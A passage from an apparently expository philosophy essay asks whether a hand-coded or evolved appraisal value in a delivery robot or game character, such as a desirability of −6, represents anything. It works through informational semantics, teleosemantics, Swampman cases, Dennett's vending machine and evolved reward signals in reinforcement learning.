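| 0.9, then 0.3 | Chance of arrival | Chance of the merger | Depth of the water in metres |
| −6 | Desirability of the blockage | Change in expected profit, in thousands of dollars | Change in volume in cubic metres |
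| Response below −5 | Search a list of routes | Search a list of other investments | Search a list of outlet pipes |
| 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | Blameworthiness of the other robot | Share of the fund in one company, if 80% is in shares and half of that is in the company | Share of the outflow through one pipe, if 80% leaves on the north side and half of that uses the pipe |

Under the trading interpretation, −6 is about something different but is still a bad result. Under the tank interpretation, it need not be bad, because the owner may have wanted to drain the tank, and losing six cubic metres would then be a good result. The arithmetic is consistent with all of these interpretations, so it doesn't determine what −6 is about or whether it is an evaluation.

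This is a case of the wider question of whether an algorithm can be fully described by its internal operations or whether the description must include a purpose in the outside world. Rapaport (2015) traces that question through the philosophy of computer science in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*. For the robot, the internal operations clearly aren't enough to determine what the variables represent.

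A program with thousands of interlocking variables fits fewer subjects than one with five, but it could still have more than one interpretation. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that indefinitely many networks of representations could be coherent, so something outside the network has to determine which of them fits our world.

The delivery robot's code is connected to the world through a sensor that responds to obstacles, not share prices, and its output turns wheels rather than placing orders with a broker. So even if the reinterpretation argument works against the program considered alone, it needs more support to work against the robot that runs it.

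### What a sensor fixes

The simplest way to use the sensor is to say that a variable means whatever it reliably carries information about. This is *informational semantics*. Brook and Stainton, in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, describe it as the view that content consists of nothing more than causal or lawlike relations between, roughly, brain states and the world. Fred Dretske had given an influential definition of the information involved in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). A signal r carries the information that something is F when:

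P(it is F | r, k) = 1, and P(it is F | k) < 1

Here k is what the receiver already knows. A ringing doorbell carries the information that someone is at the door if nothing else could have made it ring, given how the bell works.

Suppose the robot's sensor reports "blocked" only when something blocks the corridor. The report then carries information about the corridor but not about share prices, which don't affect it. This is true even if nobody reads the code, so it seems to be a good answer to both Harnad's problem and the trading interpretation.

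Equating a report's meaning with the information it carries fails when the sensor makes mistakes. Suppose that 95 of every 100 "blocked" reports come from obstacles and 5 come from smears on the lens. Given the report, the probability that the corridor is blocked is 0.95. Dretske's definition requires a probability of 1, so the report doesn't carry the information that the corridor is blocked. It does carry the information that either the corridor is blocked or the lens is smeared, because that has a probability of 1. But if this is what the report means, it is true when the lens is smeared, and the robot has made no mistake.

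Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, after the "or". The stuck fuel gauge raised the same difficulty. Lowering the required probability to 0.95 would let the report carry the information that the corridor is blocked, but it would still carry the "or" information, with a higher probability. A defender of the theory would then need some other reason to choose the reading on which the robot can be wrong.

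Dretske tried to solve the problem with a learning period. On his account, a signal gets its content from what it carries information about while the system is learning under good conditions, and later false alarms count as errors. Jerry Fodor objected that a smear would have triggered the signal during the learning period too, if one had occurred. In any case, a robot whose detector a programmer wrote by hand never had a learning period, so Dretske's solution doesn't apply to it.

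Fodor proposed that errors depend on correct uses, but correct uses don't depend on errors. On this view, smears trigger "blocked" only because obstacles do, whereas obstacles would trigger it even if smears didn't. This may not help the robot. If its sensor detects interruptions in a beam of light, obstacles and smears both trigger the report by interrupting the beam, so the report may be about the beam. Many later theories appeal to a state's function and treat a false alarm as a failure to perform it.

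### Why an evaluation is harder to ground

Suppose that someone solves the disjunction problem for "blocked". There would still be difficulties with −6.

The program calculates −6 from the stored numbers 10, 0.9 and 0.3, so −6 carries more reliable information about them than about the corridor. Informational semantics therefore seems to support the estimate reading, on which a smeared lens doesn't make −6 wrong. The information about the stored numbers is still incomplete, because a goal worth 20 whose chances fell by 0.3 would also give −6.

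The 10 is a bigger problem because a programmer typed it in and it never changes. By Dretske's definition, a number that could not have been different carries no information, because observing it can't raise the probability of anything. The sensor connects the 0.3 to the corridor, but nothing comparable connects the 10 to how much the delivery matters.

Yet the value of arrival determines whether the blockage is desirable or undesirable. Suppose a second robot has the same sensor and the same map, but its programmer typed −10 as the value of arrival because its job is to keep parcels away from the ward. In the same corridor, it would compute a desirability of +6 for the blockage. The two robots would evaluate the blockage in opposite ways even though they have the same information about the world.

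Goals raise a further difficulty for the view that a state means whatever it reliably occurs with. The robot stores the goal "parcel at the ward" only while the parcel isn't there, so on this view the goal would mean that the parcel hasn't arrived yet. The view was built for states that represent how things are, and it fits goals poorly because a goal specifies how things are to be.

An engineer could try to tie values to the robot's condition, for example by making the value of recharging rise as the battery runs down. That number would carry information about the battery's charge, but this wouldn't establish that a low charge is *bad* for the robot. Critics who complain that computers don't care about anything would deny that it is.

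### Kinds of grounding

Much of this debate uses the word "grounding", and people often mean different things by it. Coelho Mollo and Millière, who are mainly interested in large language models, distinguish five kinds. The robot examples here are additions:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing in the world that it is about, such as "blocked" to the robot standing in the corridor.
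- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to sensory or motor representations in the same system, such as "blocked" to a stored camera image.
- Relational grounding connects it to other representations, such as −6 to the 10, the 0.9 and the 0.3.
- Communicative grounding is agreement between speakers about what they mean, as when a nurse and the robot establish which ward "the ward" is.
- Epistemic grounding connects it to a store of knowledge, such as "ward" to the hospital's database of rooms.

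Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question, because the other kinds rely on representations whose own meaning still needs explaining. They classify Harnad's own solution as sensorimotor grounding, so they think it has the same problem. Connecting "blocked" to a camera image, for example, does not explain what makes the image about the corridor.

They illustrate the point with an imaginary brain implant, the *sensorigraph*, which records everything a person senses and every movement the person makes. Scientists fit it to millions of people at birth and train a neural network to predict how the recordings continue. The network would richly connect words to sights, sounds and movements. But it would learn only from recordings of other people's dealings with the world, much as a language model learns only from their text. So this sensorimotor grounding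 wouldn't by itself make the network's states refer to anything, and adding more cameras to the delivery robot wouldn't be enough either.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think a state refers to something only if it has a causal-informational connection to that thing and evolution, learning or training selected the state because carrying that information was useful. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, they argue that a language model attached to a robot body doesn't gain new powers of reference just because another part of the system moves around. They are more optimistic about recent models that learn from images, language and movements together, since training keeps some of these models' internal states for their role in helping the robot act successfully.

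No such training shaped the delivery robot's desirability variable. A programmer wrote it, tested it and presumably kept it because it worked. In a comment on the post, Wojciech Kryszak asks why direct design can't give a state content if training can. Engineers also tune simple devices such as temperature controllers so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. As with training, a human judges what counts as success.

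Not everyone accepts the framework. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues the problem is still unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) questions what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. It would achieve quite a lot for an appraisal variable, because a value of −6 could then be wrong about the world regardless of how anyone interpreted it. Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that such grounding wouldn't show that a system understands anything, has a mind or is conscious.

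### Authored and computed values

Without their names, authored values are much harder to interpret than values like the robot's. A stranger who had the robot's code with every name removed, and who could watch the robot at work, would see G0034 fall whenever something blocked the routes to a place the robot kept trying to reach, including in corridors nobody had planned for. The stranger could infer that G0034 registers something like a setback. If the stranger instead had the renamed code of a FAtiMA character whose author set the desirability of an insult to −7, the code would show a number that accompanies one type of event, lowers the character's mood and perhaps changes its facial expression. The stranger could see that the character reacts badly to insults, but would find no goal that the insult sets back.

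The reinterpretation argument is also stronger against authored values. A single −7 attached to a type of event can be interpreted as being about almost any subject. EMA's records of plans, causes, probabilities and other agents' intentions rule out many interpretations, including the water tank, but leave more than one.

Searle's argument applies equally to values a designer writes by hand and values a program computes. It would also apply to learned values, since a neural network on a digital computer is a running program too. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore not expect a better appraisal model to make the values mean something to the agent.

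Harnad's symbol grounding problem affects the two kinds of value differently. A robot that computes desirability can have a detector for blocked corridors, even if its utilities aren't connected to anything outside it. A game character usually has no detector, because the game passes it a symbol for "insult". A defender could reply that the game is the character's world and that events there reliably cause the symbol. That seems fair for the symbol, but it doesn't explain what the −7 assigned to an insult represents for the character.

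If a game produces −7 when, and only when, someone insults the character, the number meets the strict condition of Dretske's informational semantics, which the robot's imperfect sensor doesn't. The number carries the information that an insult has occurred, but not that the insult is bad. If the designer also assigns −7 to the death of an ally, the number means "insult or ally's death".

Computed values also depend partly on designers' choices. Even EMA starts from utilities that Marsella and Gratch chose for the agent's final goals. If those numbers mean something only to the people who chose them, the same may be true of the evaluative part of every desirability value that EMA computes from them.

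## Content from function: selection, learning and design

When a smear on the lens makes the delivery robot report a blocked corridor, a theory that equates meaning with reliable causes has trouble counting that report as a mistake. *Teleosemantics* explains content by what a state is for. If the report's function is to register obstacles, the false report is an error because it fails at that function, much as a diseased heart can fail at pumping. Content then depends on what gives a state its function. For a hand-coded variable, the obvious answer is the programmer, but it isn't clear whether that is enough.

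### Functions that can fail

A thing can have a function that it is unable to perform. The philosopher Ruth Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives the example of a can opener that won't open a can however hard you force it. It is still for opening cans, whereas a piece of driftwood shaped like an oar isn't for rowing. So a function of this kind, which she calls a *proper function*, can't depend only on what a thing looks like or can do now. Millikan makes it depend on history. Roughly, a thing has F as a proper function if it meets one of these conditions:

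- It is a copy of earlier things that did F, and it exists partly because they did F.
- Something else produced it, and that producer had the function of getting F done and normally does so by making things like this one.

A human heart meets the first condition. Ancestral hearts pumped blood, which kept their owners alive and so spread the genes for hearts. A thing that meets the second condition has a *derived proper function*. For example, a chameleon's skin may take on a pattern that no chameleon has ever had, but the pattern still has the function of matching the branch under the animal, because the system that produced it has the function of matching the skin to its surroundings. Roloff argues in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that every theory of functions that appeals to past selection needs derived functions, and that they help to explain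 how new representations can have content.

A stomach also has a proper function, which is relevant to Searle's complaint that stomachs would count as cognitive. Fred Dretske, who turned to functions after his purely informational theory, proposed that a state represents what it has the function of *indicating*. A stomach's function is to digest food, not to indicate anything, so on Dretske's proposal it represents nothing, although the nerves that signal a full stomach might.

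### Four accounts of a frog

A frog shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Philosophers disagree about what the brain state that triggers this response represents, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) uses the case to compare the main versions of teleosemantics.

Dretske saw that some ocean bacteria pose a problem for his proposal. Oxygen harms these bacteria, and they contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into mud with little oxygen. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them up into water that kills them. This looks like an error if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but not if it is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north. Selection favoured magnets that indicated both, because the bacteria find the mud by following the field. In 1986 Dretske answered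 that a creature's internal state is definitely about the more distant thing, here the mud, only if the creature can learn any number of new ways to detect it. There is then no fixed list of nearer causes that the state could be about instead. By 1988 he seems to have dropped this as a general requirement, but he still held that learning is necessary for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

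Millikan instead bases a state's content on the conditions under which the mechanisms that respond to it have done their job in the past. Flies fed ancestral frogs because flies were food, so the state that triggers a frog's snap at a fly represents frog food. Her theory allows more sources of function than the others do, including natural selection, individual learning, the copying of cultural practices and derivation from a producer.

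The philosopher David Papineau holds that a desire represents the effect that natural selection or learning favoured it for producing. He then defines a belief's truth condition as the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires behind them. When I want food and go to the fridge because of a belief, that belief is true if there is food in the fridge. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau applies a similar test to the alarm calls of vervet monkeys, which run into trees when they hear the leopard call. The call is true when running into a tree is the appropriate way to survive.

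Karen Neander thought that the frog's visual system represents whatever natural selection favoured it for *responding* to. The system can't respond to nutritional value, because nothing in it is sensitive to nutrition, so the content is "something small, dark and moving". A frog that snaps at a pellet of that description makes no mistake, though it would if brain damage led it to treat an experimenter's hand as prey, as happens in real frogs. Neander added that if selection favoured responding to a nearer cause, such as light on the retina, only as a means of responding to the object, the state represents the object.

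Paul Pietroski's imaginary animals, the kimu, illustrate the disagreement with Millikan. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb a hill to see something red, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf here, because the absence of snorf is why the state helped the kimu. Pietroski pointed out that kimu would eagerly walk up to a red flag in a crowd of snorf, and might not recognise a snorf if they met one. Neander's theory gives the content "red". Millikan accepts her theory's surprising result and asks how else an animal could represent something as nutritious, since nutrition is invisible.

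### Loss and danger

Human emotions have a long evolutionary history, so they should be an easier case than a robot's variables. In *Gut Reactions* (2004), Prinz applies Dretske's approach to them. He describes a mental representation as a state that learning or evolution has "set up to be set off" by something, and argues that sadness represents loss and fear represents danger.

The difficulty is that bodily changes set emotions off more directly than danger does. Prinz agrees with William James that emotions are perceptions of these changes, so a racing heart reliably causes fear. But Prinz distinguishes what a state *registers*, which is whatever reliably causes it, from what it represents, which also depends on its function. Fear can therefore register a racing heart without representing it. Knowing that your blood vessels have constricted is not much use for survival. Running away makes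 sense as a response to danger but very little as a response to palpitations. And if these bodily changes happened only on occasions that had no bearing on our welfare, it is hard to see why evolution or learning would have given us states that track them.

For Prinz, loss is the elimination of something one values. If your pet turtle dies while you are at work, you have suffered a loss before you find out, so the loss doesn't consist in your being sad. Sadness can therefore be wrong, since alcohol, music or even pulling a sad face can make people sad when they have lost nothing.

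Prinz takes his list of contents from Lazarus, but thinks Lazarus was wrong to make judgements with those contents part of the emotions themselves. A state can represent something complicated without having parts. His example is a radar detector in a car. Its beep represents a police radar, although no part of the beep means "police" or "radar". A single number such as −6 could therefore represent a setback without containing a description of one.

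Prinz's argument about usefulness is plausible but not conclusive. He infers the function of emotions from what would have been useful for them to do, and he calls his suggestions about particular emotions first approximations. A critic could accept everything he says about evolution and still hold that a feeling only registers changes in the body, while other states do the representing.

Still, the robot's −6 is structured much like fear. The stored estimate causes it directly, as the racing heart causes fear, but −6 is useful to the robot only because the estimate usually goes down when the corridor really is a problem. If Prinz's reasoning works for fear, similar reasoning favours the chance reading of −6 over the estimate reading, so the smear on the lens would make −6 false. However, neither learning nor evolution set up the robot's variable. Prinz counts the radar detector's beep as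 a representation anyway, because somebody set it up for that purpose. This leaves open whether such a device represents anything *for itself*.

### Borrowed functions

Dretske thought that a device doesn't represent anything for itself if its function comes from the people who use it. Feser (2010) explains the point with Dretske's doorbell. When a faulty bell rings with nobody at the button, we count the ring as a false report because we take it to mean that somebody pressed the button. But the bell has the function of announcing visitors only because we use it for that. According to Scaruffi's summary in *The Nature of Consciousness*, Dretske held that people supply the functions of maps and gauges, while natural systems of representation have indicator functions of their own.

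In the robot's case, the argument starts from the claim that −6 has the function of registering setbacks only because a programmer intended it to. An intention already has content, because it is an intention to do something in particular. The content of −6 therefore depends on the content of the programmer's mental state, which makes it derived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a related reason for excluding such functions. A theory that explains original content through functions would be circular if those functions depended on intentions.

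The circularity is a problem for explaining how content first appeared in the world, but it is less clear that it matters for something built later, when people with intentions already existed. A child might never have had many of her concepts if her parents had not intended to teach her, yet her beliefs are still her own. Similarly, the argument from the programmer's intentions directly concerns only where a content came from, which is a separate matter from whose content it is now. Nicholas Shea, whose theory descends from Millikan's and Papineau's, allows representational systems to get their functions from design.

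Millikan has a more direct reply. She applies one definition of proper function to hearts, words, customs and artifacts, and argues that intentions also have proper functions, which match their contents. The programmer's intention to make the robot register setbacks has the function of making the robot do so, and the intention normally achieves this through code. The code therefore has a derived proper function. The function is derived in that it comes from a producer, but it doesn't depend on anyone continuing to interpret the code that way. If the programmer died and nobody ever read the code again, −6 would keep its function.

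This also covers the case where a programmer writes a desirability variable and forgets to connect it to anything. The variable has a function it has never performed and can't perform. Millikan recalls Christopher Robin, who says his home-made train brake is a very good brake but hasn't worked yet. We can doubt that it is very good and still accept that it is a brake.

Software also soon acquires its own history. Suppose the robot's manufacturer copies the program into a thousand more robots because the first ones delivered their parcels. Each copy then meets Millikan's first condition, since it exists partly because of what earlier copies did. Eaton (2020) argues in *Artifacts and Their Functions* that artifacts in general get their functions from this kind of history, not from their makers' intentions. If Eaton is right, the usual reason for calling the robot's functions borrowed is mistaken,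 at least for robots built after the prototype.

These replies don't refute Dretske's requirement about learning. When an animal learns that a sound means food, the brain state that indicates the sound comes to control the animal's movements *because* of what it indicates. In the robot, the programmer connected −6 to the route planner because the programmer knew what −6 would indicate, so the explanation of the detour depends on the programmer's knowledge. But natural selection, not the individual frog, connected the frog's detector to its tongue, so by this standard the content of the frog's state doesn't explain the snap either. Like the hand-coded robot, many animals acting on instinct fail Dretske's test.

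### Dennett's vending machine

Daniel Dennett argued against the contrast by claiming that human content is derived too. *Natural Teleology and Logic* quotes him describing the view he rejects, that artifacts may get their content from us but ours is "utterly underived". Dennett's example, in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), is a vending machine called the two-bitser. It goes into state Q when it accepts a US quarter, and a slug of the right size and weight can fool it. Somebody then moves the machine to Panama, where its owners want it to accept the quarter-balboa, a coin that it can't tell from a quarter. After the move, Q means that a quarter-balboa is present, and a US quarter would fool the machine, even though nothing inside it has changed.

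Dennett argues that people are in the same position as designed artifacts. He imagines somebody who wants to see the 25th century and builds a robot to protect their frozen body until then. The robot has to find energy and avoid dangers for hundreds of years, often changing its plans in ways its builder couldn't have foreseen. On the view Dennett rejects, its goals are only borrowed from the sleeper. But natural selection built human bodies in a comparable way, as machines that preserve genes. If the robot's content is derived from its builder, ours is derived from natural selection, and we have no underived content that the robot lacks.

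One objection is that natural selection has no intentions, so nobody can derive any from it, whereas a programmer really does mean something by "desirability". Dennett knows that "Mother Nature" is a figure of speech. *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* (1990) treats working out what a person means as the same kind of exercise as reading a text or working out what an artifact is for. The remaining asymmetry is that the robot has a designer who could be asked. Even the designer's answer might not settle the matter, just as the vending machine's original engineers couldn't tell its Panamanian owners what Q means now.

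Millikan agrees with Dennett that selection matters but disagrees about what follows. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2021), she says that Dennett takes interpretation to be more basic than design, so there is always some freedom in reading the purposes of nature or its products. Dennett's view puts the robot's content on a par with ours, but there may be no fact about which of the four readings of −6 is correct beyond which one makes best sense of the robot. On Millikan's theory, a fact about the past determines which reading is correct.

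### What the designers wanted

If design can supply a function, that function depends on what the designers were trying to do, and many designers of emotion software weren't trying to help the agent. In a game about bullying, for example, a FAtiMA character's author set the desirability of an insult to −7 to make the character react in a way that children would recognise. The number does this whatever goals the character has, so its proper function seems to concern the audience.

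Marsella and Gratch likewise wanted EMA's reconstruction of the actor and the pigeon to go through the changes that a frightened person goes through. The negative value attached to injury was meant to match the actor's appraisal, so teleosemantics seems to make that value about the actor, much as a pressure value in a weather simulation is about the atmosphere and not the computer. The same variable may have another function when EMA runs a virtual human that has tasks of its own.

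The delivery robot's appraisal model is much cruder, but on this theory its variables have a better claim to represent something for the agent that uses them. Its engineers need the variable to take a low value, such as −6, when the robot is in difficulty, because otherwise parcels arrive late. Realistic emotions are neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

If the out-of-date rating of the bananas had the function of tracking what helps the character survive, it still has that function just after the programmer removes the need for food, so it is mistaken whether or not the programmer notices. Some theorists, including Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith, count only recent selection, to avoid saying that an emu's wings are for flying. On their approach, a rating that stays in the code for years without doing anything useful eventually loses its function and is no longer an error. If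 the rating was only ever there to make the character look pleased, it was never about survival.

### Accidental copies

Theories that make function depend on history notoriously imply that an exact physical copy of a person could lack beliefs. In 1987 Donald Davidson described Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule replica of himself that comes into existence by chance. Swampman talks as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends notice nothing. But he has no evolutionary history and has learned nothing, so according to standard teleosemantics he has no beliefs. Millikan had already discussed such a double, which she says "falls under no norms". Its heart isn't for pumping, so the heart couldn't be defective.

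Many people find this incredible. Millikan compares the double to fool's gold. Having the right abilities is excellent evidence of having purposes, because in the actual world nothing so complicated turns up without the right history. Turning litmus paper red is likewise excellent evidence of being an acid, but it isn't what makes something an acid. Papineau replies instead that teleosemantics is a claim about what content is in the actual world, so a merely possible Swampman with beliefs wouldn't refute it. Peter Schulte objects that anyone who wants to say what content really is can't concede that a Swampman could have beliefs.

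Consciousness makes the Swampman case harder. If Swampman has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that already looks like content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske denied that physical duplicates must have the same experiences, while Neander and Papineau held that a being could be conscious without having genuine content.

A machine version is less improbable, because programs can be very short. The two instructions that subtract and multiply can fit into 64 bits, and a random string of 64 bits matches a given one about once in 18 billion billion tries. Suppose a power surge happens to write the entire delivery program into a blank robot's memory. The robot sets off with a parcel, computes −6 at a blocked corridor and takes another route. On Millikan's definition, its −6 has no function and isn't about anything, so the robot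 makes no error if a smear on the lens sends it the long way round.

This is easier to accept than the verdict on Swampman, since few people were sure that the ordinary robot had content. It is odder that content can appear without any change to the code. If the hospital likes the robot's work and copies its memory into ten others, the copies exist because of what the original did, so their −6 has a proper function. Justin Garson would loosen the definition further, so that something can gain a function without being copied if a selection process keeps it and discards its rivals. The original might then gain content when the hospital scraps a less successful robot.

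Code can also have the wrong history. Suppose a technician mistakenly loads the trading program, whose arithmetic is identical to that of the robot's own program. On the first morning, −6 still has the function of registering a fall in expected profit, although its input comes from a corridor. If the hospital keeps using the program for deliveries, −6 acquires a new function after a few months, like the vending machine in Panama. A defender of teleosemantics can accept this. But the robot avoids obstacles just as well on the first morning, so it isn't obvious why −6 should gain content for the robot only months later.

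Some philosophers therefore explain functions with little appeal to history. On Bence Nanay's account, a trait has a function if performing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. Gualtiero Piccinini appeals to regular contributions to an organism's biological goals, such as survival and reproduction. On either account, Swampman can have functions from the start, or at least functions that depend much less on his past. Neither account applies easily to a delivery robot, which doesn't reproduce and has no biological goals.

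### Reward signals that evolved

We can compare designed variables with selected ones using a real experiment. In *Emergence of Emotional Appraisal Signals in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2016) report that selection produced signals that resemble appraisals. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward over time. A programmer usually writes the formula for the reward, but Sequeira and colleagues had a computer search for it using *genetic programming*, which repeatedly selects the formulas that perform best and varies them to produce new ones.

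The search began with a random population of reward formulas built from quantities available to the agent, such as how often it had visited a place, how valuable an action had proved and how far away a goal seemed. An agent used each formula while hunting prey in small grid worlds, and the formula's fitness was the total number of prey the agent caught. The fittest formulas survived, and the program altered or recombined the others to make the next generation.

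The agents couldn't perceive everything relevant, and the worlds were designed to make this matter. In one, the positions of food and water varied. In another, the value of a prey animal changed with the season. A third had a fence in the way, with a setting that rose by one, up to 30, each time the agent crossed the fence. Appraisal theory played no part in the search.

Five signals emerged from the most successful formulas:

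- Fitness: the agent's estimate of the external reward for an action.
- Value: the estimated long-term return from an action.
- Advantage: how good an action is compared with the best one available.
- Predictability: how probable the next state was, given the action.
- Novelty: how unfamiliar a state is, with a negative sign.

If Q(s, a) is the estimated long-term value of action a in state s, the usual way to write such an advantage is:

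advantage(s, a) = Q(s, a) − the largest Q available in s

This is zero for the best action and negative for any other.

Sequeira and colleagues then tested the signals in larger worlds modelled on Pac-Man. They gave agents a weighted sum of the five signals as a reward, tried many sets of weights, and compared these agents with ones that learned from the external reward alone. The combined signals guided learning better, though the 2016 summary doesn't include the size of the improvement.

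They compared the signals with the main dimensions that psychologists have found in human appraisal only after this: novelty, intrinsic pleasantness, relevance to motives, power and coping, and social dimensions. They report that the signals have properties similar to those of human evaluations. None of the five signals concerns other agents, though, so none resembles blameworthiness. The closest thing is in Sequeira, Melo and colleagues' *Emerging Social Awareness*, which adds social signals to the rewards of several agents learning together. *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* (2019) describes those appraisals as direct encodings of altruism, but rewarding an agent for being considerate is different from having it judge that another agent is to blame.

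The resemblance is also less surprising than it sounds. *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* points out that such "appraisals" are standard reinforcement learning tricks under another name. Rewarding novelty, for example, is an ordinary way to encourage exploration. The criticism is aimed mainly at a companion study by Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2014), in which people designed the appraisal features and the computer optimised only their weights. *Q-Learning with Basic Emotions* (2016) lists these features as novelty, motivation, valence and control. The evolved signals have a better claim to independence because nobody chose them in advance, but the researchers did choose the ingredients, including visit counts and action values.

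The critics add that the learned rewards work only in the worlds that produced them. The Pac-Man test partly answers this objection, because the evolved signals were useful there too. But Sequeira and colleagues searched for new weights for Pac-Man, so the test doesn't show that a complete evolved reward formula would transfer.

Whatever one calls the signals, they have the kind of history that Millikan's first condition requires. Later formulas contain parts copied from earlier ones, and those parts are there because they helped agents catch prey. People chose catching prey as the test, which a sceptic could say makes the functions borrowed, but nobody assigned a meaning to the internal states that helped agents pass it. Shepherds likewise bred dogs for how well they herded, without assigning meanings to the dogs' internal states, and this hardly makes a sheepdog's perception of a sheep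 the shepherd's.

### The same formula with two histories

Suppose a programmer defines desirability for one delivery robot as 10 × (new estimate − old estimate), and a genetic search in a simulated hospital finds the same formula for another. If the search scored robots by how many parcels they delivered, and the formula survived because it sent robots around real obstacles, then on Millikan's theory the two variables probably have the same content. The programmer's variable has a derived function and the evolved one has a direct function, but both are there to help parcels arrive, and in the same way.

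The contents could differ if, in the simulation, the corridors that got blocked also had wet floors, where robots slipped and broke. The obstacles would have cleared within seconds, but robots with the formula did well because turning back kept them off the wet floors. The evolved −6 would then resemble the kimu's state. On Millikan's account it would mean something like "wet floor ahead", while on Neander's it would still concern the obstacle. The programmer's −6 would be about the chance of arrival, even though the robots would have the same code and do the same thing in the same corridor.

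Without the quirk, and extending each theory a little beyond the cases its author had in mind, the likely verdicts on −6 are these:

| Account | A programmer wrote the formula | Selection produced the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Whatever the programmer assigned, probably the chance reading, as derived content | The estimate reading, or the chance reading if the robot can learn new ways to detect a setback |
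| Millikan | The chance and command readings together | The same |
| Papineau | No content of its own until selection or learning favours the variable | The command reading if −6 works like a desire, the chance reading if it works like a belief |
| Neander | No content of its own until something like natural selection favours the variable | The chance reading, or simply "the way is blocked" |
| Prinz | The harm reading, but only as the radar detector represents police radar | The harm reading, if the robot values anything |

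Papineau has to narrow down the content of the command, because selection favoured the variable for several effects. The variable makes the planner search, the search gets the parcel to the ward, the hospital renews its contract, and the manufacturer copies the code. Papineau proposed that the most immediate effect that the variable contributes as a single part of the system determines the content. The command is then "find another route" rather than "get the contract renewed", although critics doubt that his rule always yields one answer.

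Neander's theory has trouble explaining how a state could represent a probability. It covers sensory states and requires that what a state represents be able to cause it. An obstacle can cause −6, but it is doubtful that a probability of arriving can. Todd Ganson raised a similar objection about distance, which people often judge from cues that are only statistically connected with it. If the objection succeeds, either Neander's account has to be revised or −6 represents only the obstacle.

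The harm reading comes only from Prinz, who gets it by including the organism's values in what an emotion represents. What injures an animal usually also reduces its chance of leaving descendants, so selection favours states that track injury. Selection among delivery robots needn't favour such states, because the manufacturer might make more copies of a robot that wears out its motors to deliver every parcel on time than of one that protects its motors and arrives late.

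## Content from the processes that read the variable

Under Millikan's theory, the −6 that keeps robots off wet floors and the −6 that gets parcels delivered have different contents, because the two detours succeed under different conditions. A variable's content therefore depends more on the process that reads it than on the process that sets it. Engineers can also test this part of the theory by changing the number or the process that reads it and observing what goes wrong.

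### What the consumer needs

Papineau applies two of Millikan's terms to vervet monkeys' alarm calls. The monkey that gives a call is its *producer*, and the monkeys that respond are its *consumers*. The consumers look up at the eagle call, look down at the snake call, and run into trees at the leopard call. These responses determine what each call represents.

In "Biosemantics" (1989), Millikan applied this idea to states inside a single animal. In the frog, the producer is part of the visual system, and the consumers are the systems that control snapping and digestion. The producer responds to specks of all kinds, but the content is "food" because the consumers need food. She treated Dretske's magnetic bacteria the same way. They need oxygen-free water, so the pull of their internal magnets represents oxygen-free water, and a bar magnet that misleads them causes a real error.

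The condition need not hold often. *Normal* conditions, in Millikan's sense, are the ones that held on the occasions that explain why the consumer's response survived. A sign's usual cause wouldn't settle its content. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, a set of course notes, points out that a red face can come from sunburn, exertion, overheating or embarrassment. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) gives the example of blinking. People blink whenever something comes too close to an eye, and many of these blinks are useless, but we have the reflex because a few of them keep something out. A robot's blockage alarm could similarly be wrong nine times out of ten and still be about blockages, if the tenth detour saved enough time to make up for the nine unnecessary ones.

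### Describing and directing at once

*Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* begins with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. When a list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag if the list is a shopping list, but in the list if it is an inventory of what somebody bought. The shopping list is *directive* and the inventory is *descriptive*.

Millikan argues that some simple representations both describe the world and direct action. A hen's food call brings her chicks to the food, and this effect explains why hens make the call, so the call directs the chicks to come and eat. But coming helps them only if food is there, so the call also describes food as being there. Millikan calls these pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories with a head at each end.

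The call is more than a description and a command joined together, because it leads the chicks straight to running, without reasoning. A belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet leads to action only when the person combines it with a goal, such as keeping dry, and works out what to do.

The delivery robot's −6 resembles the hen's call if any value below −5 immediately starts a search for another route. In that case, the −6 means both "the chance of arrival has fallen" and "find another way", so the chance reading and the command reading are both right. Desirability in EMA is less like the call because the agent's response also depends on how much control it has.

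Ward (2026) proposes a stricter test for directive representation. A directive state must help a system reach an outcome as conditions vary, and its contribution must be separable from any particular behaviour. The robot's −6 probably fails this test because it always starts the same search. The stored goal "parcel at the ward" is a better candidate, since it stays the same while the robot turns left, turns right or waits for a lift.

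### Senders and receivers

The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied how signals could acquire meanings that nobody assigned. His models build on a game that David Lewis described in 1969. A sender sees which of two states the world is in and sends one of two signals. A receiver, who sees only the signal, chooses one of two acts, and both players gain if the act suits the state.

The players begin by choosing at random, but each becomes more likely to repeat a choice that succeeded. If the two states are equally likely, this simple learning produces a reliable code. Chance determines which signal goes with which state, so the labels matter as little here as in the robot's code. With more than two states, the players sometimes get stuck with a code that uses one signal for several states.

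Skyrms measures the information that a signal carries about a state by how much the signal changes the state's probability:

information = log₂ [P(state | signal) / P(state)]

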